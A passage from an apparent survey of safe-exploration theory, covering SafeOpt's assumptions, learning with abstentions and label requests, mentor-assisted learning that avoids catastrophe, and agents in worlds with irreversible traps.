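If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds one within ε of the best it can safely reach. That setting may be far worse than the best overall. Suppose the patient's comfort falls below 5 between strengths 5.5 and 7 and then rises to 10 at strength 10. No chain of safe steps crosses the gap, so SafeOpt never reaches strength 10. Sui and colleagues point out that an algorithm that learns the function only to within ε cannot establish that any setting outside the reachable set is safe.

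*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids the gap by requiring a set of safe starting points that meets stronger conditions. For linear constraints, the set needs to grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. That helps in a simple problem, but someone has to supply the extra safe points.

Numerical measurements also make a small risk δ much more useful than yes-or-no labels do. In SafeOpt, δ covers the chance that noise misleads the learner, and more measurements can reduce that chance. Under Sui and colleagues' formula, reducing δ from 1% to 0.01% at the hundredth trial widens the confidence intervals by a factor of less than two. In the game with a single kind of apple, the same reduction divides the learner's chance of finding out that the apples are good by a hundred.

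People often judge safety with a yes or no instead of a number. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) considers an agent that learns by trial and error from such answers. With noisy numerical feedback, the agent can determine the safety of almost every state except those close to the boundary, but with exact yes-or-no labels, it remains unsure about every state between the observed safe and unsafe ones.

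Feedback without numbers can still show how close an action is to being unsafe. In one setting of *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024), the learner sees only which of several constraints was picked at random, and those closest to being broken are most likely to be picked. A passenger gives similar information by saying whether the speed, the gap to the next car or the braking bothers them most, even on a drive that is safe in every respect.

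### What the safety guarantee relies on

SafeOpt reduces the risk of a bad trial by relying on assumptions about the function, and if an assumption is wrong, the learner may find out only through an unsafe trial. In the example, suppose comfort can change by 4 per unit of strength instead of the assumed 2. The learner would still treat strength 3, the first step away from the starting point, as safe, but the patient's comfort there could be as low as 1.

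Fiedler, Menn and colleagues point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that the learner can't safely estimate the Lipschitz constant from scratch, because each measurement it uses has to be safe already. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) argues that people may find this constant more intuitive to estimate from data than the alternatives. But its guarantee assumes that the constant is known, along with a safe set of starting states and how each action changes the state.

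The confidence intervals are another weak point. Sui and colleagues' formula for their width needs a bound on the RKHS norm, a measure of how large and how rapidly varying the function is. Fiedler and colleagues consider such a bound very difficult to derive from ordinary knowledge of a problem.

The formula also gives very wide intervals. At the hundredth trial with δ = 1%, the interval extends at least 484 predicted standard deviations on either side of the prediction, even if the term for the complexity of the model is only 1. With intervals this wide, a learner may be unable to show that any new setting is safe. According to Fiedler and colleagues, all the implementations they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, often two, three or four standard deviations.

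They tested how much safety this gives up by generating 100 random functions, with 10,000 noisy data sets for each, and checking whether the true function stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction. On average, it went outside in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the rule works well for some functions and very badly for others.

They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one such function, with the two-standard-deviation rule and a Lipschitz constant set 10% above the function's steepest slope. In 2,862 runs, it tried at least one unsafe setting. The Lipschitz constant was valid and the model had the right kind of smoothness, so the conditions were fairly favorable to the algorithm. The test shows that a safety theorem no longer guarantees safety once the program departs from its conditions, but it doesn't give the failure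 rate for real robots or patients.

Fiedler and colleagues propose two repairs. The first uses newer formulas that give much narrower intervals while keeping the guarantee. The second, LoSBO, bases safety on the Lipschitz constant alone and uses the Gaussian process only to decide which safe setting to try. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reviews methods that tune machines by fitting a model to a few trials. It notes that finding an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant isn't trivial in practice, and it lists earlier safety violations that came from wrong settings in the Gaussian process.

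Newer methods change the assumptions but still need some. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) uses only the Gaussian process to decide what is safe, so its safety depends on how well that model describes the function. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) replaces the Lipschitz constant with the RKHS norm, and criticizes most other algorithms for fixing the width of their intervals in advance. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) computes its intervals differently. All three start from at least one setting already known to be safe.

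This is because, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, nobody can certify any course of action as safe without some prior knowledge of how the system behaves. Likewise, the learner with the four colour rules can't take its first bite until someone rules out D.

These methods suit problems where a single failure is unacceptable. Fiedler and colleagues note that if a robot can crash during training without damage, a few crashes may be worth the faster learning. In that case they recommend an algorithm that counts crashes as failed trials.

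### Labels from somewhere else

The learner can also shrink its version space without tasting anything if someone else labels an apple that it refuses. The packing plant's test does this, as do the reviewers who audit items that a content filter has passed, and so would a [mentor who answers when the learner asks for help](#). This works only if the labels are right and the labeler can tell good apples from rotten ones without running the same risk. If the labeler has to take a bite to find out, the learner has only passed the danger to someone else.

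## Can asking for help or abstaining replace risky trials?

The packing plant's test reveals an apple's label without putting anyone at risk, but it takes time or money, so the plant has to choose which apples to test.

*Some Label Efficient Learning Results* (Helmbold and Panizza, 1997) studies how few labels a learner needs. The learner hears from N experts about each case, and one of them is always right. It makes a prediction and then decides whether to ask for the label, which it sees only if it asks. A wrong prediction counts as a mistake only if the learner didn't ask, because a learner that asks can wait for the answer before it acts.

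With enough requests, the learner never makes a mistake. It asks whenever the surviving experts disagree, and each answer eliminates at least one of them, so they all agree after at most N − 1 requests. With a smaller fixed quota, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T. If the experts are the four colour rules, Helmbold and Panizza's formula for the best learner gives these results over 10,000 apples:

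| Requests allowed | Expected mistakes in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 4,999.5 |
| 2 | 2,499.5 |
| 3 | 0 |

A single request for help is almost useless because the adversary can make the learner use it on a half-red apple. Two rules are still consistent with the answer, and until the stream ends the adversary repeats a shade that they classify differently, so the learner can only guess.

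If the quota L grows with the stream, the learner can do much better by asking at random. It follows the majority of the surviving experts and, whenever they disagree, asks with probability L/T. It then makes at most (T − L)·log₂N/L mistakes on average, which is 990 with 1,024 experts, 10,000 apples and 100 requests. When L is at most N/3, no learner that follows the majority can guarantee fewer than 2T/(9L) mistakes, or about 22 in this example.

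The learner asks at random because an adversary that could predict its requests would make the majority wrong whenever the learner didn't ask. The chance of asking can vary from apple to apple. To keep the average at 100 mistakes with 1,024 experts, Helmbold and Panizza's improved learner asks 9% of the time when the experts split evenly and 1% of the time when one expert disagrees with all the others.

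### Testing instead of tasting

A learner that follows the majority tastes every untested apple that most experts call good, so all 990 of its mistakes could be bites of rotten apples. To avoid harm, a learner can taste an untested apple only when every surviving rule calls it good. If the rules disagree, it tests the apple with probability p and otherwise discards it.

This learner never bites a rotten apple. The table compares it with the apple-tasting conversion on the class with one good kind, over 10,000 apples with p = 0.01:

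| How the learner explores | Rotten bites (average, at most) | Good apples missed (average, at most) | Tests (average, at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By tasting | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| By testing | 0 | 99 | 100 |

Each test replaces one bite of a rotten apple, and the learner misses about as many good apples as before. Without tests, a learner following the same strict tasting rule would never learn anything, as proved in the previous section.

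### Learners that say "I don't know"

A learner that tests every doubtful apple misses no good ones either. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) call this KWIK learning, after the title of their paper, *Knows What It Knows*. For each case, the learner either answers or says "I don't know", and it sees the label only when it doesn't answer. The run fails if any answer is wrong (or, for numerical answers, more than a set distance ε from the truth), and the chance of failure must be at most δ. The theory counts how often the learner says "I don't know".

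If the class is finite and the labels have no noise, the learner can say "I don't know" whenever the surviving rules disagree. The label it then receives eliminates at least one rule, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts fights and another prevents them. The owner wants to predict whether there will be a fight based on who is present. With 20 regulars there are more than a million possible groups, but only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker. The owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 379 times.

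Li and colleagues point out that an apple-tasting learner requests a label by making a particular prediction. KWIK separates the request from the prediction, but the learner may need many more labels. Suppose there are a million kinds of apple and exactly one is rotten. An apple taster makes at most one mistake, but a KWIK learner may have to ask about 999,999 kinds to avoid that mistake. For conjunctions of n features, a learner that sees every label can guess "rotten" when unsure and make at most n + 1 mistakes, whereas the number of times a KWIK learner may have to abstain grows as 2^(n/2).

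Numerical labels can greatly reduce how often a learner needs to say "I don't know". If every label gives the distance from some unknown point on a plane, the learner can locate the point after saying it three times, even though the class has infinitely many rules. A yes-or-no label usually carries much less information.

### What a few mistakes can save

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) showed that allowing even one mistake can greatly reduce the number of abstentions. The learner in that paper sees the label after every round, even when it abstains.

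Suppose apples come in 99 shades and the rule is a single cut-off, which gives 100 possible rules. A learner that may make no mistakes can be forced to abstain 99 times. A learner that may make one mistake can use this method:

1. It counts how many surviving rules call the apple good and how many call it rotten.
2. If the smaller group has at least ten rules, it abstains. Whatever the label is, at least ten rules are eliminated.
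3. If the smaller group has fewer than ten rules, it follows the larger group.
4. If that prediction is wrong, at most nine rules survive. From then on, the learner abstains whenever they disagree.

The learner abstains at most nine times before its mistake and eight times after it, so it needs at most 17 abstentions instead of 99. Sayedi and colleagues compare the problem to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, you must try the floors in order from the bottom. With two, you can skip floors until the first egg breaks, then check the skipped floors one at a time with the second.

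Their general method allows k mistakes and abstains at most

$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}$$

times. For k = 1, adjusting the cutoff as the number of rules falls improves this to √(2|H|).

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the exact number for every class. They extend Littlestone's tree by having the adversary mark, at each apple, the branch it will take if the learner abstains. If the learner guesses, the adversary takes the branch that makes the guess wrong. The extended Littlestone dimension for k mistakes is the largest m for which some tree forces at least m rounds of mistakes or abstentions on any learner that makes at most k mistakes.

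Their optimal learner works out how large this dimension could still be after a wrong "good", a wrong "rotten" and an abstention, and chooses the option with the smallest number. For a single cut-off with n possible positions, the dimension is the largest t that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1}\binom{t}{i}\le n$$

With a million shades, and so 1,000,001 possible cut-offs, the two results compare as follows:

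| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions, at most, by the general method | Mistakes and abstentions together, exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1,414 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 3 | 126 | 70 |
| 4 | 79 | 42 |
| 19 | 39 | 19 |

The last column is the same as the earlier limits on false positives for a million shades, where the learner could instead make k false negatives. For cut-offs, abstaining uses up as many rounds as biting rotten apples did.

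There are two problems with using these savings to avoid harm. First, the mistake in the egg method may be biting a rotten apple, because when only a few rules call a very red apple rotten, the learner tastes it without asking. Second, if the only mistake allowed is discarding a good apple, an adversary can still make the learner abstain 98 times by showing the 99 shades from reddest to palest and calling each one good, so that each label eliminates one rule.

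The other problem is that the learner must see its mistakes. With one good kind among a million, allowing one mistake reduces abstentions from 999,999 to zero, but only because the learner sees the label of the first good apple it discards. If it saw labels only when it abstained, it could repeat that mistake for the rest of the stream.

### When only abstaining reveals the label

Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, study this harder case. One of their examples is a smart speaker that can either classify a request itself or send it to a large, accurate model in the cloud. It learns the right answer only for the requests it sends. The feedback is the reverse of apple tasting:

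| Learner's choice | Apple tasting | Gangrade and colleagues' setting |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Sees the label | Sees nothing |
| Hold back | Sees nothing | Sees the label |

A smart speaker gets feedback when it sends the cloud a request it could have handled itself, but not when it answers a request itself and gets it wrong.

The rules in the class may also abstain. Gangrade and colleagues compare the learner with the rule that abstains least among those that make no mistakes. If that rule abstains on 2,000 requests and the learner on 2,100, the learner has 100 excess abstentions.

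Because rules can abstain, a learner can no longer avoid all risk by asking whenever the surviving rules disagree. In KWIK, every rule commits to an answer, so when rules disagree, the label eliminates at least one of them. A rule that abstains on an example can't be wrong about it, so the label doesn't eliminate that rule. The class always includes the rule that abstains on everything, so a learner that waited for all surviving rules to agree on an answer would abstain forever.

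Their algorithm therefore takes some risks:

1. If all the surviving rules give the same response, the learner gives it too.
2. If they disagree, the learner abstains with probability p, sees the label, and eliminates every rule that gave a wrong answer.
3. If it doesn't abstain, it gives any answer that some surviving rule gives.

Step 2 causes at most pT excess abstentions on average. A bad rule makes about 1/p errors on average before the learner catches one, so with N rules the learner expects fewer than N/p mistakes. For a fixed number of rules, choosing p = T^(−μ) gives mistakes of order T^μ and excess abstentions of order T^(1−μ). Ignoring constants, over 10,000 cases the learner could make 100 mistakes with 100 excess abstentions, or 10 mistakes with 1,000 excess abstentions.

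No learner can improve on this trade-off by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Suppose a learner has two rules, one that always abstains and one that always answers, and the second is either always right or wrong 0.5% of the time. If the second rule is always right, every abstention is an excess one, so the learner must limit its abstentions. But a learner that abstains too rarely may never catch the second rule's errors. If a learner averages 100 excess abstentions over 10,000 cases when the second rule is perfect, Gangrade and colleagues' bound implies at least 17 mistakes when that rule is wrong 0.5% of the time.

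Gangrade and colleagues keep both mistakes and excess abstentions to about √T, which is better than the T^(2/3) rate for paid tests. They note that the general theory would suggest T^(2/3) here too. The rule they compete with never makes a mistake, so one wrong answer is enough to eliminate any other rule, whereas the paid-test learner has to average over noisy labels.

The guarantee is weak for short streams. Gangrade and colleagues' theorem bounds mistakes by 9N·ln(2N/δ)/p with probability at least 1 − δ, where N is the number of rules. With only two rules, p = 0.01 and δ = 1%, the bound is about 10,800, more than the 10,000 cases in the stream. It also grows slightly faster than N. If the cases arrive at random, a modified algorithm has a bound that depends on N only through logarithmic factors. Gangrade and colleagues leave open how the best bound depends on N when an adversary chooses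 the cases.

They tested the modified algorithm with 600 rules on image recognition and on readings from gas sensors. Every rule made some mistakes, so they eliminated a rule only when it had made too many observed errors. The learner's mistakes and abstentions came close to those of the best rules chosen afterwards with every label visible. This suggests that the method can work without a perfect rule, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

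### Asking a mentor how to avoid catastrophe

In all these models, a mistake adds one to a count. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study mistakes that cannot be undone. In each round the learner sees a case and either chooses an action or asks a mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows which action it would take, and that action counts for the round. The payoff μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through the whole stream:

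$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\text{mentor's action})-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\text{learner's action})$$

The regret, R_T, is the mentor's probability of survival minus the learner's. If the mentor would survive with probability 99% and the learner with probability 96%, the regret is 0.03. The learner never sees a payoff, because nobody observes how close a safe action came to disaster.

A taster who only wanted to survive wouldn't need a mentor, because discarding every apple is safe. Plaut and colleagues don't assume that any one action is safe in every situation. A car, for example, may have to brake in one situation and swerve in another.

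The goal is for total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows, while the learner asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds. This is stricter than the usual goal of sublinear regret, which allows the number of disasters to grow without limit as long as the average regret per round goes to zero.

The total regret can shrink as the stream's length T grows, even though a longer stream gives the learner more chances to go wrong. This happens only because a learner that expects a longer stream is more careful from the start. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), which extends the approach to environments with states, notes that regret cannot fall during a run, at least when the mentor is optimal. It also suggests that the goal can be read as keeping total irreversible damage small.

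The learner also needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If the mentor took some action in a similar case x′, taking the same action in the current case x is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do now:

$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\bigr|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Here π is the mentor's policy, which gives its action in each case, and L is a constant.

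### Why asking occasionally is not enough

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that in general the learner must keep asking for help in a constant share of rounds to avoid almost certain catastrophe in the worst case. More precisely, if the number of requests grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1.

For example, suppose a million cases arrive, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and L = 1. The adversary cuts the interval into 10,000 sections and flips a coin for each to decide which of two actions is right. The right action is always safe, while the wrong one's chance of causing a catastrophe rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle.

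If the learner asks 1,000 times, it finds the right action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the learner's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have survived.

With a million sections instead of 10,000, local generalization would make the wrong actions so mild that a learner that always guessed would survive about 88% of the time. The proof therefore uses more sections than the learner has requests for help, but fewer than there are rounds. The result holds even if the learner knows L and all the cases in advance.

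### When asking occasionally does work

The adversary needs a mentor whose policy can differ in every section. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. Either the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or it has a finite VC dimension and the cases are "smooth", meaning no small region is much more likely than it would be if cases were spread evenly. They conclude that a policy class that is learnable when no mistake is catastrophic is also learnable when some are, provided the learner can ask for help.

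Their algorithm combines a standard method for weighting experts with a check for unfamiliar cases:

1. The learner replaces the policy class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives them equal weights.
2. In each round, it asks the mentor with a fixed probability p. When it does, it lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor.
3. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and considers the action that the policy recommends.
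4. It looks for the closest earlier case in which it asked and the mentor chose that action. If the distance is more than ε^(1/n), where n is the number of dimensions, it asks the mentor. If not, it takes the action.

Steps 2 and 3 limit how often the learner departs from the mentor's policy, and step 4 limits how dangerous each departure can be. By local generalization, a wrong action that passes the check in step 4 adds at most L·ε^(1/n) to the risk in that round.

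For a million cases on a line, the theorem sets ε to 0.0001 and p to 0.1. If L is 1, each wrong action adds at most 0.0001 to the risk. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner takes about 100 wrong actions, so its total added risk is about 1%. It asks for help in about 10% of rounds.

In general, again leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both rates get much worse as n grows:

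| Dimensions | Regret after a million rounds | Share of rounds with a request | Rounds needed for a regret of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 1 million |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 10 billion |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 10⁴² |

With ten dimensions, the learner would ask for help in most rounds for a very long time. The table shows only what the proven rates imply, and another algorithm might do better. Plaut and colleagues also list the running time as an open problem, because the learner has to update every policy on its list. For a class with a Littlestone dimension of 5 and a million rounds, the bound on the size of that list is about 5 × 10²⁸, too many policies for any computer to update.

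Local generalization is also a strong assumption, because an edible mushroom and a poisonous one can look almost the same. Plaut and colleagues reply that cases only need to be similar under some suitable description, which may include more than appearance, and that the algorithm doesn't need to know L. In practice, step 4 could use software that detects unfamiliar inputs, but the guarantee would then depend on whether that software treats the two mushrooms as different. Plaut and colleagues expect some assumption of this kind to be necessary. If every departure from the mentor were certain to be catastrophic, the learner would have to avoid mistakes altogether, which they show is impossible even with smooth cases and a finite VC dimension.

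### Mentors who make mistakes

The mentor in this theorem doesn't have to be perfect, because regret compares the learner with the mentor. But a learner that copies an unsafe mentor is also unsafe. If the mentor causes a catastrophe once in a thousand rounds, it has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding one for 10,000 rounds, so even a learner with no regret would almost certainly fail. To have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe over those 10,000 rounds, the mentor can cause one only about once in a million rounds.

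Plaut and colleagues respond that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. They add that even if the mentor is bound to fail eventually, their rates still limit how quickly the learner becomes unsafe. Requiring an almost always safe mentor is a reasonable condition for using the theorem, but someone else still has to find and check that mentor, which is difficult.

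If the mentor's errors are random, the learner can ask more than once. Suppose each answer is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of five answers is then right about 99% of the time. Li and colleagues analyse a similar problem in which the learner has to estimate the probability that a coin lands heads. To get within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs about

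$$\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

observations, or about 1,060 for an error of five percentage points and 99% confidence. They leave open whether there is a general way to adapt noise-free KWIK learners to noisy answers.

Repeated questions don't help if the mentor is consistently wrong about half-red apples. The answers then follow a rule with a few exceptions. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that if the labels may depart from the best rule in up to l cases, a learner that guarantees fewer than l mistakes may have to abstain an unlimited number of times, even when the class contains a single rule. For example, suppose that rule calls every apple good, but one kind may be an exception. A learner that must make no mistakes then has to ask about every new kind.

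If the learner may make k mistakes, with k at least l, the number of mistakes and abstentions together is at most

$$e\,(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1-l)}$$

With 1,000 rules and two exceptions, this is about 8,150 for two mistakes but only 136 for four. Mistakes are counted against the answers the learner receives, so a learner that repeats the mentor's error about an apple counts as correct.

### Mentors who are slow or don't know

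Asking also takes up the mentor's time. With one dimension, a learner that asks in 10% of a million rounds needs about 100,000 answers. The theory gives every answer the same weight, although a doctor may check one case at a glance and need an hour for another. Gangrade and colleagues leave open what happens when the penalty for abstaining varies, and whether the learner knows the penalty before it decides.

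In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor's action also takes effect in the same round as the request. Their example is a robotic vehicle whose human driver can take over in an emergency. The theorem applies to that vehicle only if the driver can act in time, so it may not cover a driver who needs several seconds to understand the situation.

The label a learner gets by abstaining can be wrong. In the gas-sensor experiment, the learner's rules used data from eight sensors. When the learner abstained, it received the output of a model that used all 16. The experiment therefore measured how well the learner matched the 16-sensor model, including any mistakes that model made.

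A mentor who admits not knowing is safer than one who guesses, but the learner can't eliminate any candidate rules from an unanswered question. If the same kind of apple keeps arriving, the learner can ask again, taste it and risk harm, or discard it without learning whether it was good.

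## What does this mean for agents in worlds where some damage is permanent?

In all the models so far, the next apple arrives whatever the learner did with the last one. Even the model with catastrophes compares the learner and its mentor on the same sequence of cases. But a taster that eats a poisonous apple may die before it can use what it learned.

A Markov decision process describes a world in which actions have lasting effects. It has a set of states. The current state and the learner's action determine the chances of each next state. The learner also receives a reward between 0 and 1 each round. Regret now means how much less reward the learner collects than someone who acted well from the start.

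### Two doors

Suppose a learner stands in a hallway with two doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 every round, and the other to a room that gives a reward of 0 every round. Neither room has a way out. The learner knows all this except which door is which.

Opening either door shows the learner which room is the good one, but by then it can't go back. Suppose it opens the left door with probability q, and 10,000 rounds follow. It expects to lose 10,000 × (1 − q) if the left room is the good one and 10,000 × q if the right room is. These two losses add up to 10,000, so whatever q is, the learner expects to lose at least 5,000 in one of the two worlds.

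Refusing to choose doesn't help either. If the hallway has a bench that gives a reward of ½ per round, a learner that never leaves it loses 5,000 in both worlds.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of worlds to show that every algorithm has regret proportional to T in at least one of them. The bad room is a trap, which Kosoy defines as a state that forces regret of this size on any learner that reaches it. In the earlier game with a single kind of apple, a rotten bite caused a loss of c, and the expected loss reached 5,000 when c equalled the length of the stream. A trap always causes a loss of about the length of the stream, because the learner loses every remaining round.

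Most theory of learning by trial and error avoids the problem of permanent damage. Some theories assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, so it can undo every mistake. Others put the learner back at the start after each attempt. A third approach compares the learner only with the best it could do from its current position, so a learner locked in the bad room counts as doing perfectly. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret in this weaker sense, over a wide enough range of worlds, eventually enter every trap they come across.

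### Agents that must try everything

The weaker standard looks harmless, since it only requires an agent to do well eventually. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that it leads to ruin. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every world whose probabilities a computer program can calculate,

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

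Here ν is the world, h is the history up to round t, and V is the expected future reward, weighted towards the near future and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first term is the highest value any policy could achieve from this point on, and the second is the value the agent's policy π achieves.

The theorem also assumes that the true world contains no heaven, meaning no course of action that brings nearly the maximum reward forever. Under these two assumptions, the agent has to try everything it keeps having the chance to try:

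1. Suppose the agent keeps meeting black apples, and it tastes 20 of them and then never tastes another.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical, except that the 21st black apple brings the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never tastes that apple, so its record is the same in both worlds and it behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second world, the agent passes up a value of 1 every time it meets a black apple. It keeps getting less than that, because the true world has no heaven and the agent's experience is the same in both.
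5. The gap therefore never closes, and the agent isn't asymptotically optimal in the second world.

The same argument applies to any finite sequence of actions that a program could prescribe. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't test it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

An agent that keeps trying everything will also try things that could destroy it. Suppose it keeps getting recognizable opportunities to do something with a one in 1,000 chance of destroying it. Its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 37%, and that chance falls towards zero as the attempts continue. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent stops getting recurring opportunities where its probability of causing the event is at least some fixed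 value. If the event is the agent's own destruction, they describe the agent as either destroyed or incapacitated.

"Incapacitated" is a strong word for the second outcome. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world could normally find some way to destroy itself, so one that can't must have lost many of its abilities. But the formal condition also holds if the danger of each attempt shrinks towards zero, for example because the agent's surroundings become steadily safer, and such an agent need not have lost any abilities.

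Under the theorem, the destruction could be arbitrarily far off. A version for agents that are optimal only on average applies just to opportunities that come up in a steady share of rounds. But Cohen and colleagues note that the conclusion holds even without the no-heaven assumption for every asymptotically optimal agent devised so far, including one based on Thompson sampling.

They also describe their results as applying to any agent that can't rule out any computable world in advance, which is broader than what they prove. AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable worlds, can't rule any out, but it may stop exploring. Their example gives an agent two buttons. The safe one gives a reward of 0.5 every round. The other gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with even odds that it will always give 0. If each round's reward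 counts 10% less than the one before, trying the second button at once is worth 0.59, against 0.5 for the safe one. If the agent tries it in round 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever give 1 is 1 in 103, and another try is worth less than 0.46.

The agent therefore gives up on the second button, and if that button starts giving rewards in round 1,000, the agent never finds out. It is like a taster that discards good apples for the rest of the stream. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep trying.

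### Letting a mentor do the exploring

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It hands control to a mentor whenever it expects the mentor's actions to teach it a lot, and otherwise does what looks best given its current beliefs. Mentee's starting beliefs leave only a finite amount to learn, so the chance that it defers falls to zero. In the long run, its policy does at least as well as the mentor's.

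One test put Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with reward dispensers and with traps that give a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where every trap was, which made the test a favourable one, and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

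Mentee can still enter a trap. Its exploration is safe if the mentor is safe, but when it acts on its own beliefs, they may be wrong about a place the mentor never visited.

### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with this gap by making the agent distrust its best guess. The agent keeps a list of possible worlds, each with a weight that shows how likely the agent thinks it is. Each round goes as follows:

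1. The agent takes the most probable worlds until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share β, such as 95%.
2. For each plan, it finds the lowest value that any of those worlds gives, and it prefers the plan whose lowest value is highest.
3. It draws one possible world and one possible mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. If the result beats the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its plan.

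Suppose the agent gives 97% weight to a world in which a new kind of apple is good and 3% to one in which it is fatal. With β = 95%, the agent considers only the first world and may eat the apple. With β = 99%, it must consider both, and eating the apple has a worst-case value of zero.

The safety proof turns the heaven argument round. For any event E that has never happened, there is a twin of the true world in which everything is the same until E happens and the reward is zero forever afterwards. Nothing in the agent's record can count against this twin before E happens. If β is high enough to keep the twin on the agent's list, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another action or defers. With w as the twin's starting weight, Cohen and Hutter's bound amounts to

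$$\Pr(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{w}$$

This covers the agent's whole lifetime, and nobody has to define E or even recognize it. But some program must be able to detect E within the time and memory limits that define the list of worlds, or the twin isn't on the list.

The bound requires extreme pessimism. If the twin starts with a weight of one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs β = 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter reply that a long initial period of mentor-led actions would raise the weight of the true world. That period would raise the twin's weight by the same factor, so their ratio would stay fixed. If the twin is a thousand times less likely than the true world, its weight can't exceed about one in a thousand, and a 99% guarantee then needs β of at least 99.999%.

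After the mentor has caused E once, the theorem also no longer protects against the agent causing it, because the event has a precedent.

The agent's performance guarantee is like Mentee's. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and its probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. A trapped agent could also meet that standard, so the protection against traps comes entirely from the theorem about unprecedented events. The agent can also do better than its mentor. If heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

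### An advisor who never enters a trap

Cohen and Hutter's results don't show how quickly the agent improves. Kosoy gives a rate, but for a much smaller set of possible worlds. Each of the learner's finitely many hypotheses describes a world with finitely many states and how an advisor behaves in it. In every hypothesis, the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and it takes a long-term optimal action with at least some probability ε.

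The learner picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a stretch of rounds. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would have some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe whichever hypothesis is true, and the learner takes it. If not, the learner lets the advisor act and updates its beliefs. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls too low.

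This learner acts like the strict taster, which bites an apple only if every surviving rule calls it good. The strict taster never learned anything, but this learner can, because the advisor's actions give it evidence that doesn't depend on its own trials. In the two-door example, the learner has one hypothesis for each door, and the advisor always opens the good one. The learner asks once, the advisor opens the good door, and both end up in the good room.

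Kosoy measures the length of the problem by a horizon, roughly the number of future rounds that still matter to the learner. Regret grows as the 3/4 power of the horizon, and the number of requests grows as the 1/4 power. Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 gives a regret of 1,000 and ten requests.

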